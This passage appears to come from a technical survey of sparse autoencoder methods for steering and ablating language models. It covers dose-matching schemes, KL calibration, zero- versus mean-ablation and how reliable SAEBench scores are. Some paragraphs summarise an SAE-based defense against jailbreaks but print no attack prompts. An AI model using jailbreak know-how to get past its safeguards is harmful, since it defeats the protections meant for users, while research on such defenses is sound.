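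Keeping the error is better for finding out how the original model uses a latent's contribution, but the error may still contain part of the feature. Dropping the error tests whether the SAE's latents are enough to produce the behavior, but it also removes unrelated information that the model needs. Circuit graphs have the same problem and often include the errors as separate nodes.

Delisle and Tan tested the "is" and "are" edit with the error term kept and with it dropped, using rankings that left out latents overlapping with PC1. Dropping the error term raised the edit's success rate from 9% to 34% in GPT-2 and from 32% to 67% in Pythia-1.4B. The error term may have preserved information about the original subject, which would have counteracted the edit. However, the two experiments also used different test sentences and rules for choosing the five latents, so the error term may not explain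 the whole gap.

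## Steering at comparable strengths

Shrinkage and thresholds can affect steering by addition only through the choice of the strength α, which researchers often base on the latent's activations. If one SAE then steers better than another, it may be only because its α was larger.

### Ways to set the dose

The simplest way to set steering strength is to use a fixed coefficient. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added 5d during text generation for every latent they tested, where d is the latent's decoder direction. Each d has length 1, so every edit had length 5. This allows different SAEs for the same layer to be compared using edits of the same size. But an edit of length 5 is large for a feature whose activation never exceeds 2 and small for one that often reaches 50.

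Steering strength can be set as a multiple of the latent's maximum activation. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) add αMd, where α is the steering factor, M is a scale such as the latent's maximum activation, and d is its direction. Suppose two SAEs have learned the same direction, but the maximum is 5 in one and 4 in the other, perhaps because an L1 penalty has shrunk the second. Steering at five times the maximum then adds 25d with the first SAE and 20d with the second. If the behavior appears only above 22d, the first SAE succeeds and the second fails, even though their directions are identical. The second would need a factor of 6.25 to reach 25d. M also depends on the sample of text used to measure it, since a larger sample is likely to contain a stronger activation.

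The dose can instead depend on the size of the activation vector x. Jedryszek and Crook multiplied the coefficient by the root mean square of the numbers in x. This scale doesn't depend on the SAE, but it varies between tokens, so a token whose vector is 20 times as long as another's gets a push 20 times as long. In a model with massive activations, the first token could therefore receive an enormous edit. In their search over settings, this method got the best average rating from an LLM judge, while a fixed coefficient often produced a clear change in more of the outputs.

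Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, control the length of the edited vector instead. They steer CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its vector with vectors for text labels. After adding the edit, they rescale the vector to its original length, so the edit can only rotate it. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length rotates the original vector by 45 degrees, and one ten times as long rotates it by only 84 degrees.

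Researchers can also set steering strength by matching two edits on their length or on how much they change the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) steer language models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. To compare defenses, they choose for each one the setting that gives the most safety without lowering any measure of usefulness by more than the same fixed amount.

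| Dose | Length of the edit | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient α | α | The length of d, if it is not 1 |
| α times maximum activation M | αM | Shrinkage, the sample of text |
| α times the size of x | Proportional to the size of x | The token |
| Matched length | The same as a reference edit | The choice of reference |
| Matched output change | Whatever gives the same change | The reference and the model's sensitivity |

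### One SAE with two sets of activations

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, tested whether how strengths are matched affects the result. They compared edits that used the same SAE, latents and sentences, but took activations either from the SAE's encoder or from a nonnegative least-squares refit, the same procedure that tests for shrinkage. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which don't use an L1 penalty, so L1 shrinkage can't explain the differences.

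Most of the tests used subject–verb agreement. A prefix such as "The teacher near the drivers" should continue with "is", and "The teachers near the drivers" with "are". For a group of 6 or 12 latents, Zhang and colleagues took the difference between the activations on the two prefixes and added it to the model's activations on one of them, the recipient:

v = Σᵢ (zᵢ(donor) − zᵢ(recipient))dᵢ

They did this at every token except the first and last, and counted a transfer if the model then preferred the donor's answer. They also measured the edit's effect, meaning how far it moved the difference between the two answers' logits. The effect gap is the absolute difference between the effects of the refit edit and the encoder edit. The encoder edit is the reference, but a small gap doesn't mean that either edit describes the model correctly.

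Total-norm matching multiplies the refit edit by one number so that its length, over all tokens together, equals that of the encoder edit. KL calibration also uses one number per input. It searches between 0 and 2 for a multiplier that makes the two edits change the next-token distribution by the same KL divergence, to within about 1%. These are the average gaps, in logits:

| Test | Inputs | Total-norm matching | KL calibration |
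|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Gemma-2-9B | 165 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| Agreement, Gemma-2-2B | 62 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.1-8B, 32,768 latents | 112 | 0.127 | 0.012 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.1-8B, 131,072 latents | 188 | 0.160 | 0.017 |
| The same Llama SAE, new sentences | 304 | 0.181 | 0.021 |
| Reflexive gender, Gemma-2-2B | 42 | 0.075 | 0.041 |

KL calibration left a smaller gap than matching the lengths every time. In the test with 188 inputs, the gap was about 0.17 with no rescaling, so matching the lengths hardly helped. All these gaps are small compared with the encoder edits' median effects, which ranged from 3.3 to 4.6 logits in the earlier tests.

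Small differences in effect can still change a yes-or-no result. If the model starts with a 3-logit preference for "is", an effect of 3.1 logits switches it to "are", but an effect of 2.95 does not. For the new sentences, Zhang and colleagues fixed the material and the analysis before measuring anything. The encoder edit produced transfers on 175 of 304 inputs. With total-norm matching, the refit edit lost 11 of those transfers and gained 1 on another input. With KL calibration, the two edits agreed on all 304 inputs, though on Gemma-2-9B the refit edit still lost one transfer.

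### When matching lengths works better

A single multiplier can't correct an edit that is too strong at one token and too weak at another. Suppose the encoder edit has length 3 at one token and 4 at the next, while the refit edit points in the same direction at each token but has lengths 4 and 3. Both have a total norm of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so total-norm matching changes nothing. Matching the length at each token multiplies the refit edit by 3/4 at the first token and 4/3 at the second, which makes the two edits identical.

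The result was similar in the gender test, where a prefix such as "The female baker beside the lamp could admire" should continue with "herself". On the 24 inputs where all three methods succeeded, the average gap was 0.012 with matching at each token, 0.047 with KL calibration and 0.085 with total-norm matching. The refit and encoder edits were almost parallel, with an average cosine of 0.998, but their lengths were distributed differently across tokens. The sample is small, partly because matching at each token failed on the other 18 of the 42 eligible inputs, and Zhang and colleagues could not estimate a confidence interval.

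Matching the length of two edits also doesn't guarantee similar effects when their directions differ. Zhang and colleagues searched for alternative activations that reconstructed x essentially as well as the encoder's and gave edits of the same length at every token, but in directions as far from the encoder's as the search could find. The median cosine between the two edits on Gemma-2-9B was 0.83. On the 478 of 504 inputs where KL calibration succeeded, the average gap between their effects was 0.752 logits before calibration and 0.028 after. The number of inputs where only one of the two edits produced a transfer fell from 77 to 8.

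### Why output calibration is only a diagnostic

KL calibration uses the model's output on the same input that the researcher is evaluating, which would be an unfair advantage in a contest between steering methods. Suppose "is" and "are" were the only possible next tokens. The KL divergence would then depend only on the new probability of "is", so two edits that lowered this probability and had equal KL divergences would necessarily have the same effect. Their agreement would therefore not be evidence about the SAE.

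Agreement isn't automatic, because a real vocabulary has many other tokens. To see how much the two answers contributed to it, Zhang and colleagues removed them from the distribution before matching. On the new Llama sentences, the gap rose from 0.021 to 0.029 and the refit edit lost two transfers. In the gender test, calibration without the answers matched the KL divergence on all 40 inputs but was worse than no calibration, with the average gap rising from 0.089 to 0.139. Matching an edit's effect on the rest of the vocabulary therefore doesn't ensure that it changes the answer by the right amount.

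Someone who steers a deployed model has to choose the strength in advance. Zhang and colleagues tested this by scaling the constructed activations with a single multiplier chosen from other inputs. The average gap fell from 0.876 to 0.704 on Gemma-2-9B and from 0.561 to 0.313 on Gemma-2-2B, much smaller drops than with calibration on each input. On Gemma-2-9B, the gap grew on 216 of 346 inputs. Most of the close agreement therefore depended on having each input's own output.

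Calibration can be used to test whether two edits still differ when they change the output by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues compared the agreement latents with a random group of six latents, weakening the agreement edit until its KL divergence matched that of the random edit. On the 25 of 34 inputs where they could match the two, the agreement edit moved the answers by 0.730 logits on average and the random edit by 0.098. The agreement latents therefore had a more specific effect at that strength. However, the strength was very low, and neither edit produced any transfers.

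### Steering with different kinds of SAE

Comparing SAEs adds another difficulty, because their latents differ as well as their activations. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six values of L0 from about 50 to 820. They measured interpretability by having an LLM describe each latent and then predict which passages would activate it. For steering, an LLM judge gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

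They tested six strengths for each latent, chose the best one using five instructions, and scored it on five others. Because each SAE gets its own best factor, this tuning removes most of the problem caused by the SAEs' different maximum activations (5 and 4). The test therefore compares the SAEs at their best strengths rather than at equal ones.

More interpretable SAEs tended to steer slightly better. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE in a pair steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, but −0.22 at 520 and −0.05 at 820. With only 15 SAEs at each level, only the correlation at 50 is clearly different from zero. A good description of what activates a latent is therefore weak evidence that the latent will steer well, especially in a less sparse SAE.

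The choice of latents made a much larger difference. Wang and colleagues amplified each latent after the neutral prefix "From my experience," and measured how much the probability of the model's top token changed. They then steered with the latents that changed it most. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. They tried several selections for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so some of this gain probably comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores.

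Wang and colleagues also report that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after they select the latents that steer best (τ = −0.069). But they calculated this figure from the percentage gain in steering score, not the final score. If interpretable SAEs start with higher scores, the same absolute improvement is a smaller percentage for them. The result therefore doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the selected latents.

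Jedryszek and Crook tested a different kind of regularization, an L2 penalty on the weights of a TopK SAE (k = 40) on Pythia-70M. Because they fixed the length of the decoder directions, the penalty acted only on the encoder. It left 1,699 of 16,384 latents in use. They steered with 300 of the surviving latents from each SAE, testing each latent on three prompts at strength 5. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it.

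Most of that doubling depends on which latents were counted. Jedryszek and Crook needed a description of what each latent represents to judge success, so they left out 115 of the regularized SAE's 300 latents, which had no valid description. The regularized SAE succeeded in 72 of the remaining 555 attempts (13%), compared with 57 of 900 (6%) for the SAE without the penalty. Counting the excluded attempts as failures would lower the regularized SAE's rate to 72 in 900, or 8%.

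The penalty made the latents more reproducible, raising the share that appeared across three training seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But it barely changed the overlap between decoder directions at k = 40 (0.043 without it and 0.042 with it), so reduced mixing probably doesn't explain the better steering. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly works by making the dictionary smaller. They did not test this directly by comparing the penalized SAE with an ordinary one of about 1,700 latents.

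The L1 penalty did have an advantage in a third comparison. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) steered three language models to plan short, safe or long paths through a grid. They trained autoencoders on attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a model reads from. Their method moves all the latents in small steps toward the average activations for the desired type of path, rather than adding a decoder direction.

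One experiment compared an L1 penalty on the activations with an L2 penalty, which discourages large activations but doesn't favor exact zeros. The latents reached the target about equally well with either penalty. But the L2 version caused more movement relative to the averages for the other two types of path, by a factor of up to 4.9. This suggests that sparsity reduces side effects, even though the L1 penalty also shrinks activations.

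However, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas measured this movement inside each autoencoder's own latents, not in the paths the model produced. The same penalty weight may also regularize the two versions by different amounts. Their tests on the model's paths compared optimization using the L1 autoencoder with the same optimization applied directly to the queries. On Qwen3-4B, the autoencoder reduced invalid paths from about 25% to 21% and raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points for short paths, 0.4 for safe paths and 0.6 for long ones.

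### Why L0 may not affect a steering score

An SAE whose L0 is too low tends to mix features, so steering with it should have more side effects. But SAEs with quite different L0 values could still get similar steering scores.

One is the selection of latents. If only 1% of a 16,000-latent dictionary were free of mixing, that would still leave 160 clean latents. A researcher who picked the best few would find good ones at almost any L0, while one who picked at random would mostly get mixed latents. Wang and colleagues' large gains from selection suggest that this matters in practice.

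Tuning the steering strength can also hide the mixing. In the earlier example, a latent labeled f₁ pointed along 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₀. Raising the strength by 4% restores the intended amount of f₁. The unwanted f₀ remains, but it lowers the score only if it makes the text less fluent or less relevant. A better test would match interventions on the desired effect and then compare their side effects.

Some methods barely depend on individual directions. Chatzoudis and colleagues multiply all of an image's active latents by γ and add λ times the resulting change in the reconstruction. Before rescaling, the edited vector is

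x + λ(γ − 1)(x̂ − b)

This formula depends only on the sum of the separate directions. Training at a low L0 can mix features because mixing lowers reconstruction error, so this method might even work better with a mixed dictionary than with the correct one at the same L0. The effect of steering does seem to depend on reconstruction error. When Chatzoudis and colleagues used one SAE for several datasets, steering raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on CIFAR-100, where the FVU was about 0.21, but lowered it by 3.0 points on a dataset of bird species, where the FVU was about 1.93.

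Assogba and colleagues' jailbreak defense shares this property to a lesser degree. They run the SAE on harmful requests with and without a jailbreak and find latents whose activations differ consistently. They then add the average difference for the top n latents, multiplied by α. If n included every latent, the edit would be the difference between two average reconstructions, regardless of how the dictionary divided it among latents. Good defenses used tens to hundreds of latents, so errors in individual directions could partly cancel.

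The choice of latents also mattered. Assogba and colleagues select latents by comparing the same words in both prompts and filtering the latents statistically. On Llama-3.1-8B, with the same SAE throughout, removing either part of this method worsened the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Removing both made the model safe but much less useful.

The range of L0 values could also be too narrow. If the best L0 is around 200, as it was for probing on Gemma-2-2B, a comparison of SAEs with L0 between 20 and 100 would include only SAEs with too few active latents. If their latents all mixed features to about the same degree, the comparison would show little difference in steering.

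### Where higher doses stop helping

Comparisons at matched strength are easiest to interpret when a larger dose produces more of the same effect, but eventually it no longer does. On CIFAR-100, Chatzoudis and colleagues got the best accuracy with λ = 2.1 and γ = 1.5. The formula turns these into a dose of 2.1 × 0.5 = 1.05, which adds roughly one extra copy of the image's difference from the average. Larger values lowered accuracy, although every setting they tested still beat CLIP without steering.

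The settings reported as best have λγ between 2 and 3, but settings with the same product can give different doses. With λγ = 3, the dose is 1 if γ is 1.5 and 2 if γ is 3. Researchers who copy a recommended setting should therefore calculate the size of the edit it produces.

Steering a language model more strongly often weakens some other ability. Assogba and colleagues found that as their defense made models safer, instruction following declined roughly linearly, while scores on a knowledge test often changed little. The strength of their defense depends on both α and the number of latents. If n latents have perpendicular directions and equal average differences, the edit's length is proportional to α√n. Using 100 latents at α = 1 then gives an edit as long as using 25 at α = 2, though probably in a different direction. Reporting only α would therefore leave out much of what determines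 the edit's strength.

Where researchers apply the edit also affects how much they can increase its strength. When Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas increased the strength in the residual stream, the model's predictions changed rapidly while success at the task improved less and less. Steering the attention queries gave similar control and changed the predictions much less.

Calibration can itself require large edits. With the constructed activations on Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues couldn't match the encoder edit's KL divergence on 26 of 504 inputs using multipliers up to 2. Raising the limit to 4 matched 20 of them, at a median multiplier of about 3. Since these edits were originally as long as the encoder's, rescaling made them about three times as long, which may take the model outside its usual range of activations. The average gap on these 20 inputs was 0.392 logits, compared with 0.028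 on the inputs that matched below 2. Excluding hard-to-match inputs therefore makes the two sets of activations look more alike than they are.

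## Ablation and the size of the damage

Zero-ablation doesn't require choosing a strength, as steering does, because the latent's own activation sets the size of the edit. Interpreting the damage is harder. If removing a latent lowers the correct answer's logit by only 0.1, the model may hardly use the feature, or the latent may capture only part of it.

### Zeroing, averaging and partial suppression

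Zero-ablation and mean-ablation can give very different results for a latent that is nearly always active. Suppose its activation is always between 9 and 11, with an average of 10. Zero-ablation subtracts about 10 on every token, which may give later layers an activation unlike any they normally receive. Mean-ablation changes the latent by at most 1, which removes the information in its variation but keeps its usual level. For a latent that is active on 1% of tokens at strength 10, the average is 0.1, so the two edits are almost the same.

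Partial suppression reduces an activation without always removing it. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared zeroing with four such methods. Their own method estimates how likely an activation of size z is under each of several concepts. If π(z) is the resulting probability that the activation came from the target concept, the new activation is

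z′ = (1 − π(z))z

For example, suppose the only concepts are sports and business, and an activation of 10 is four times as likely in sports articles as in business articles. To suppress sports, the method takes π = 0.8 and lowers the activation to 2. If the activation were equally likely under both concepts, the method would only halve it. The method does not change activations more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target concept's average.

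Fereidouni and colleagues measured selectivity as the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. They also measured the increase in the language model's perplexity. A Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents gave these results:

| Task | Selectivity, zeroing | Selectivity, partial | Perplexity increase, zeroing | Perplexity increase, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 0.34 |
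| News topics | 0.60 | 0.60 | 4.8 | 0.23 |
| Emotions | 0.12 | 0.23 | 5.5 | 0.08 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.28 | 0.40 | 3.9 | 0.11 |
| Named entities | 0.38 | 0.51 | 3.0 | 0.16 |

On news topics, zeroing was as selective as partial suppression but raised perplexity about 20 times as much, probably in part because partial suppression removes less.

Any large enough edit damages a model, so each type of ablation needs a control that makes an equally large edit to unrelated latents. For zero-ablation, the control latents should come from the same SAE, be active about as often and make contributions of about the same size. For mean-ablation, they should vary as much around their averages. A latent that is always at 10 is a poor control for one that switches between 0 and 20, because mean-ablation leaves the constant latent unchanged. For partial suppression, the control should remove the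 same total amount. The control latents must also be active on the tokens where the researcher measures the damage, since ablating a latent that doesn't fire has no effect.

### What a small effect can mean

Suppose two latents each contribute 1 to the strength of a feature, and a later neuron outputs that strength up to a maximum of 1. Ablating either latent leaves the output at 1, but ablating both lowers it to 0. Someone who tested the latents one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Ablating them together would reveal that the feature is split between them, as would directional ablation along the feature.

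Later layers can also compensate for the damage. To check for this, a researcher can measure the ablation's direct effect on the output with those layers' contributions held at their original values, then repeat the ablation and let the layers respond. If the correct answer's logit falls by 2 in the first test and by 0.5 in the second, the later layers have offset 1.5 of the drop. If the effect is small in both tests, and remains small when similar latents are ablated too, the feature is probably unimportant on those inputs.

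A small average can also hide large effects that cancel. A latent whose removal raises the answer's logit by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero. Hoang and colleagues ablated individual latents in many contexts and found that few shifted the logits in a consistent direction. Reporting the average absolute effect as well as the signed average would reveal the cancellation.

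In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) attributes a small ablation effect to redundancy. GPT-2-small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Munigety trained a small SAE on the model's layer 9 and found latents that were much more active when a particular name was the answer. On prompts where that name was the answer, ablating one of these latents lowered the correct name's lead over the other name by about 0.7 logits from a baseline of 3.8. Ablating the 15 most selective latents together lowered the average lead only from 3.71 to 3.33 and left accuracy at 98%.

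Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways for the task. But the ten most selective latents each respond to a different name, and ablating one has almost no effect on prompts with other answers. Ablating 15 latents therefore probably removes only one or two relevant ones on any given prompt. The 15 latents also explain just 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE, so other latents could carry the same name. The experiment can't distinguish this possibility from compensation by later layers.

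### The same word in different SAEs

If ablation damage depended only on the model, ablating latents for the same feature in two SAEs would cause the same damage. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (July 2026) examines this using latents that each represent a single word, because researchers know which output to check and can match the latents across SAEs by word.

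The study covers six models and three main groups of SAEs: Gemma Scope (with an older set for GPT-2-small), Llama Scope and a community collection of BatchTopK SAEs. To choose latents for ablation, the researchers compared every decoder direction with the model's embedding of every token. A latent qualified if its cosine with the closest token was above 0.2 and its relative lead over the second-closest was in the top 1% for that layer. They zero-ablated each latent wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of 128 tokens and measured the change in the logit of its closest token. The controls were other latents from the same SAE with average activations within a factor of two of the ablated latent's.

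The damage was significantly greater than for the controls in 178 of 208 layer conditions, after correction for multiple tests:

| Model and SAEs | Layers with significant damage | Median change in logit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
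| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

These effects are statistically reliable, but most are tiny, though they were larger in later layers. With Gemma Scope on Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was 0.02 logits in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. The choice of output also limits what the drop means. If a latent is active on its own word, the logit at that position measures how likely the same word is to come next, and the model rarely needs to predict an immediate repeat.

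To measure recovery, the researchers apply the model's output layer directly to the activation at the ablated layer, a method called the logit lens, and compare the word's rank before and after the ablation. A latent counts as recovered if its word's rank number no more than doubles, with some allowance for words near the top. The term "recovery" is misleading because this measurement comes before any later layer could compensate. High recovery may mean that other parts of the same activation still support the word, or that the latent had little effect on its rank to begin with. At least 99.96% of the controls also counted as recovered.

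A word's rank can also stay the same when its logit changes a lot. A word that leads by 3 logits can lose 2 and still be first. Llama Scope on Llama-3.1-8B had the highest recovery of any condition but also by far the largest median drop in the final logit. The study calls Llama Scope's latents "locally redundant", which may be true of the ablated layer but doesn't mean the model's output is unaffected.

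Another control gives better evidence of redundancy. For a few layers, the researchers also ablated the other latents whose decoder directions were closest to each word's embedding. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, ablating one of these latents lowered the word's logit by 1.3 on average, compared with 1.9 for the word's own latent. In layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the drops were 0.04 and 0.48. Several Llama Scope latents therefore seem to support the same word, at least in that early layer.

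### Comparisons within one model

The abstract describes the difference between Gemma Scope and Llama Scope as found on the same base model, but no model with Llama Scope results also has Gemma Scope or BatchTopK results. The comparison of 62–71% with 96–98% recovery is therefore also between Gemma and Llama models, with different tokenizers and dictionary sizes. The table has only two within-model comparisons of recovery, both between Gemma Scope and BatchTopK. Recovery was similar on Gemma-2-2B (71% and 68%) but not on Gemma-3-1B (91% and 68%).

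The study also paired latents for the same word within a model. These are the average changes in the word's rank after ablation, where a larger number means more damage:

| Comparison | Pairs | TopK or BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK and Gemma Scope, two Gemma models | 627 | 278 | 196 |
| Community TopK and JumpReLU, layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B | 142 | 200 | 311 |

BatchTopK latents did more damage than Gemma Scope's JumpReLU latents, but in the more controlled comparison, where both SAEs had the same width, TopK latents did less damage than JumpReLU latents. According to the study, these results imply that the activation rule alone cannot explain the differences between SAE families, so training data, dictionary size and other parts of the training recipe may also contribute.

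The evidence for a reversal is weaker than it looks. In the larger comparison, the BatchTopK dictionaries were twice as wide as Gemma Scope's. In the smaller one, the result depends on how damage is measured. With about 25 active latents per token, ablating a TopK latent lowered its word's logit by 0.152 on average, compared with 0.039 for a JumpReLU latent, so by this measure TopK latents did more damage here too. These averages include some latents without a match in the other SAE, which may explain part of the disagreement.

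For TopK, the average drop also depended on the number of active latents. It shrank from 0.152 logits at k = 25 to 0.036 at k = 100, perhaps because each latent contributes less when more can be active. For JumpReLU, the drop stayed near 0.04 as L0 rose from 14 to 95.

The difference between SAEs can be even larger for individual words. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the latent for "al", as in "et al.", lowered that token's logit by 0.38 with the Gemma Scope SAE and by 2.72 with the BatchTopK SAE. The two SAEs agreed more on code and mathematical terms, where ablation affected nearly the same number of later layers in both SAEs for 93% of pairs, compared with 29% for function words.

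Another comparison held the model, layer and activation rule fixed. On layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating latents from a community JumpReLU SAE worsened the measured outcome by a median factor of about 4.2, compared with 1.4 for Gemma Scope. The study suggests that Gemma Scope's latents do less damage because their decoder directions all have length 1, while the community SAE's directions have no fixed length.

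Decoder length can't explain this directly, because rescaling a latent doesn't change the contribution that zero-ablation subtracts. The length constraint could still affect what the SAE learns during training. It also affects the controls, because the study matched latents by activation rather than by contribution.

### In-context learning in three SAE designs

In July 2026, Hoang and colleagues published a comparison of SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They ablated latents from ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each with about 65,000 latents. The tasks tested in-context learning, in which the model follows a pattern given in the prompt. One task was to copy the word that followed an earlier sequence, and another was to apply rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin".

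For each task, they selected latents that were active at the final token of at least 90% of prompts, and checked that this held across different versions of the task. They then zeroed all the selected latents at that token, keeping the error term. The table shows accuracy after ablation on questions that the model had originally answered correctly, with the number of ablated latents in parentheses:

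| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a sequence | 95.7% (5) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
| Labeling sets of words | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| Applying invented rules | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Translating words | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

For each cell, Hoang and colleagues also ablated 20 random sets of latents of the same size, with similar activation frequencies and strengths. Average accuracy after ablating these controls was between 92% and 99%, and ablating the selected latents did more damage in every case.

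The copying task gives the fairest comparison between designs because the numbers of latents are almost equal. Ablating the ReLU latents lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and ablating the others lowered it by about 35. On the other tasks, ablating ReLU latents did less damage even though there were more of them. TopK and Matryoshka gave similar results except on the invented rules, where ablating 20 Matryoshka latents did much more damage than ablating 22 TopK latents.

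The ReLU result could reflect shrinkage, which leaves part of each feature in the error term. Another possible explanation is that the ReLU SAE divides the computation among more latents, including some that are active too rarely to pass the 90% rule. Refitting the activations before ablation would help separate these explanations. In either case, someone with only the ReLU SAE could wrongly conclude that copying barely depends on this layer's activation at the final token.

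### SAEBench's ablation scores

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included two scores based on zero-ablation in *SAEBench*. They chose ablation because steering a few latents can change behavior even when a concept is spread over many, whereas zeroing removes the concept completely only if every latent that carries it is zeroed.

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) is based on the task with professors and nurses. It measures how much a biased probe improves when researchers ablate the latents most associated with the misleading cue. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses one probe for each of several classes. If ablating the latents for one class lowers its own probe's accuracy by 0.30 and the others' by 0.05 on average, the difference is 0.25. Both scores come from probes on the SAE's output, without running the rest of the model, so later layers can't cause a low score by compensating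 for the ablation. For the same reason, a high score doesn't show that the model's behavior would change.

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs with L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They focused on ablating 20 latents at a time, although results were similar for 5 to 50. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had the best SCR and TPP scores, especially at an L0 between 40 and 200, despite slightly worse results on traditional measures such as reconstruction. Many SAEBench scores depend strongly on L0, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing designs at values from 20 to 200.

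Both scores have since done badly in an audit. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports the results of scoring the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be statistically reliable:

| Score | Latents ablated | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
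| SCR | 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP | 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 |

With 50 latents ablated, one SAE's TPP score would have to be nearly double another's for a single run of each to distinguish them. With 500 ablated, TPP and SCR scores both fell as SAEs were trained for longer, as if training made them worse. On artificial data with known features, SCR was negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality when many latents were ablated. The audit also compared four similar Matryoshka variants, each trained with three seeds. On SCR with 5 or 10 latents and on TPP with 20, each seed ranked a different variant first.

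The audit recommends against using either score to evaluate SAEs. The noise may also explain why Chanin and colleagues got conflicting results from two ablation tests when they reweighted Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs also have support beyond these scores, since these SAEs detected features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial test.

### Why activation need not predict the effect

Researchers usually choose which latents to ablate based on when they are active. In Munigety's experiment, the two most selective latents were more than 100 times as active when their name was the answer as when the other name was, yet they had the smallest ablation effects of the ten tested. Rewording the prompts left the latents nearly as active but cut their average ablation effect from 0.89 to 0.42 logits, presumably because the model had become less sensitive to them.

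*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo et al., October 2026) explains that, in general, activations on ordinary prompts don't reveal how the model would respond to a change that those prompts never produce. Suppose the first two numbers in an activation vector x are always equal on ordinary prompts, and the output depends only on the second. The first number then predicts the output perfectly on those prompts, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output.

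For ablation, the relationship between activation and sensitivity also matters. Let z be a latent's activation and Γ the rate at which the output rises as x moves along its decoder direction, which has length 1. Zero-ablation at one token changes the output by approximately −zΓ. Averaged over prompts, this is

−E[zΓ] = −E[z]E[Γ] − cov(z, Γ)

E denotes an average. The first term is the effect predicted from average activation and average sensitivity. The covariance measures whether the latent tends to be active where the model is more sensitive to it than usual. If the ablation covers several tokens, their effects add up.

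For example, suppose a latent is active on one prompt in ten:

| Share of prompts | Activation z | Sensitivity Γ | Effect of zero-ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | −0.1 | +1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.08 | +0.1 |

Based on the averages of z and Γ alone, zero-ablation should lower the output by 0.08, but it raises the output by 0.1. The covariance term accounts for the 0.18 difference. If mean-ablation replaces the latent with its average over the same prompts, only the covariance term remains and the effect is +0.18. Zero-ablation and mean-ablation can therefore have different effects even when both changes are small enough for the approximation to hold.

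Guo and colleagues tested these ideas on SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They predicted the effect of ablating individual latents in two ways, from the gradient on each prompt and from a linear probe that used the latent's direction at the final token. The gradient gave the correct sign in 91–97% of cases where the ablation had any effect, and the probe in only 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no change for about a third of the selected latents even though the gradient predicted an effect. Almost none of these latents were ever active at the final token.

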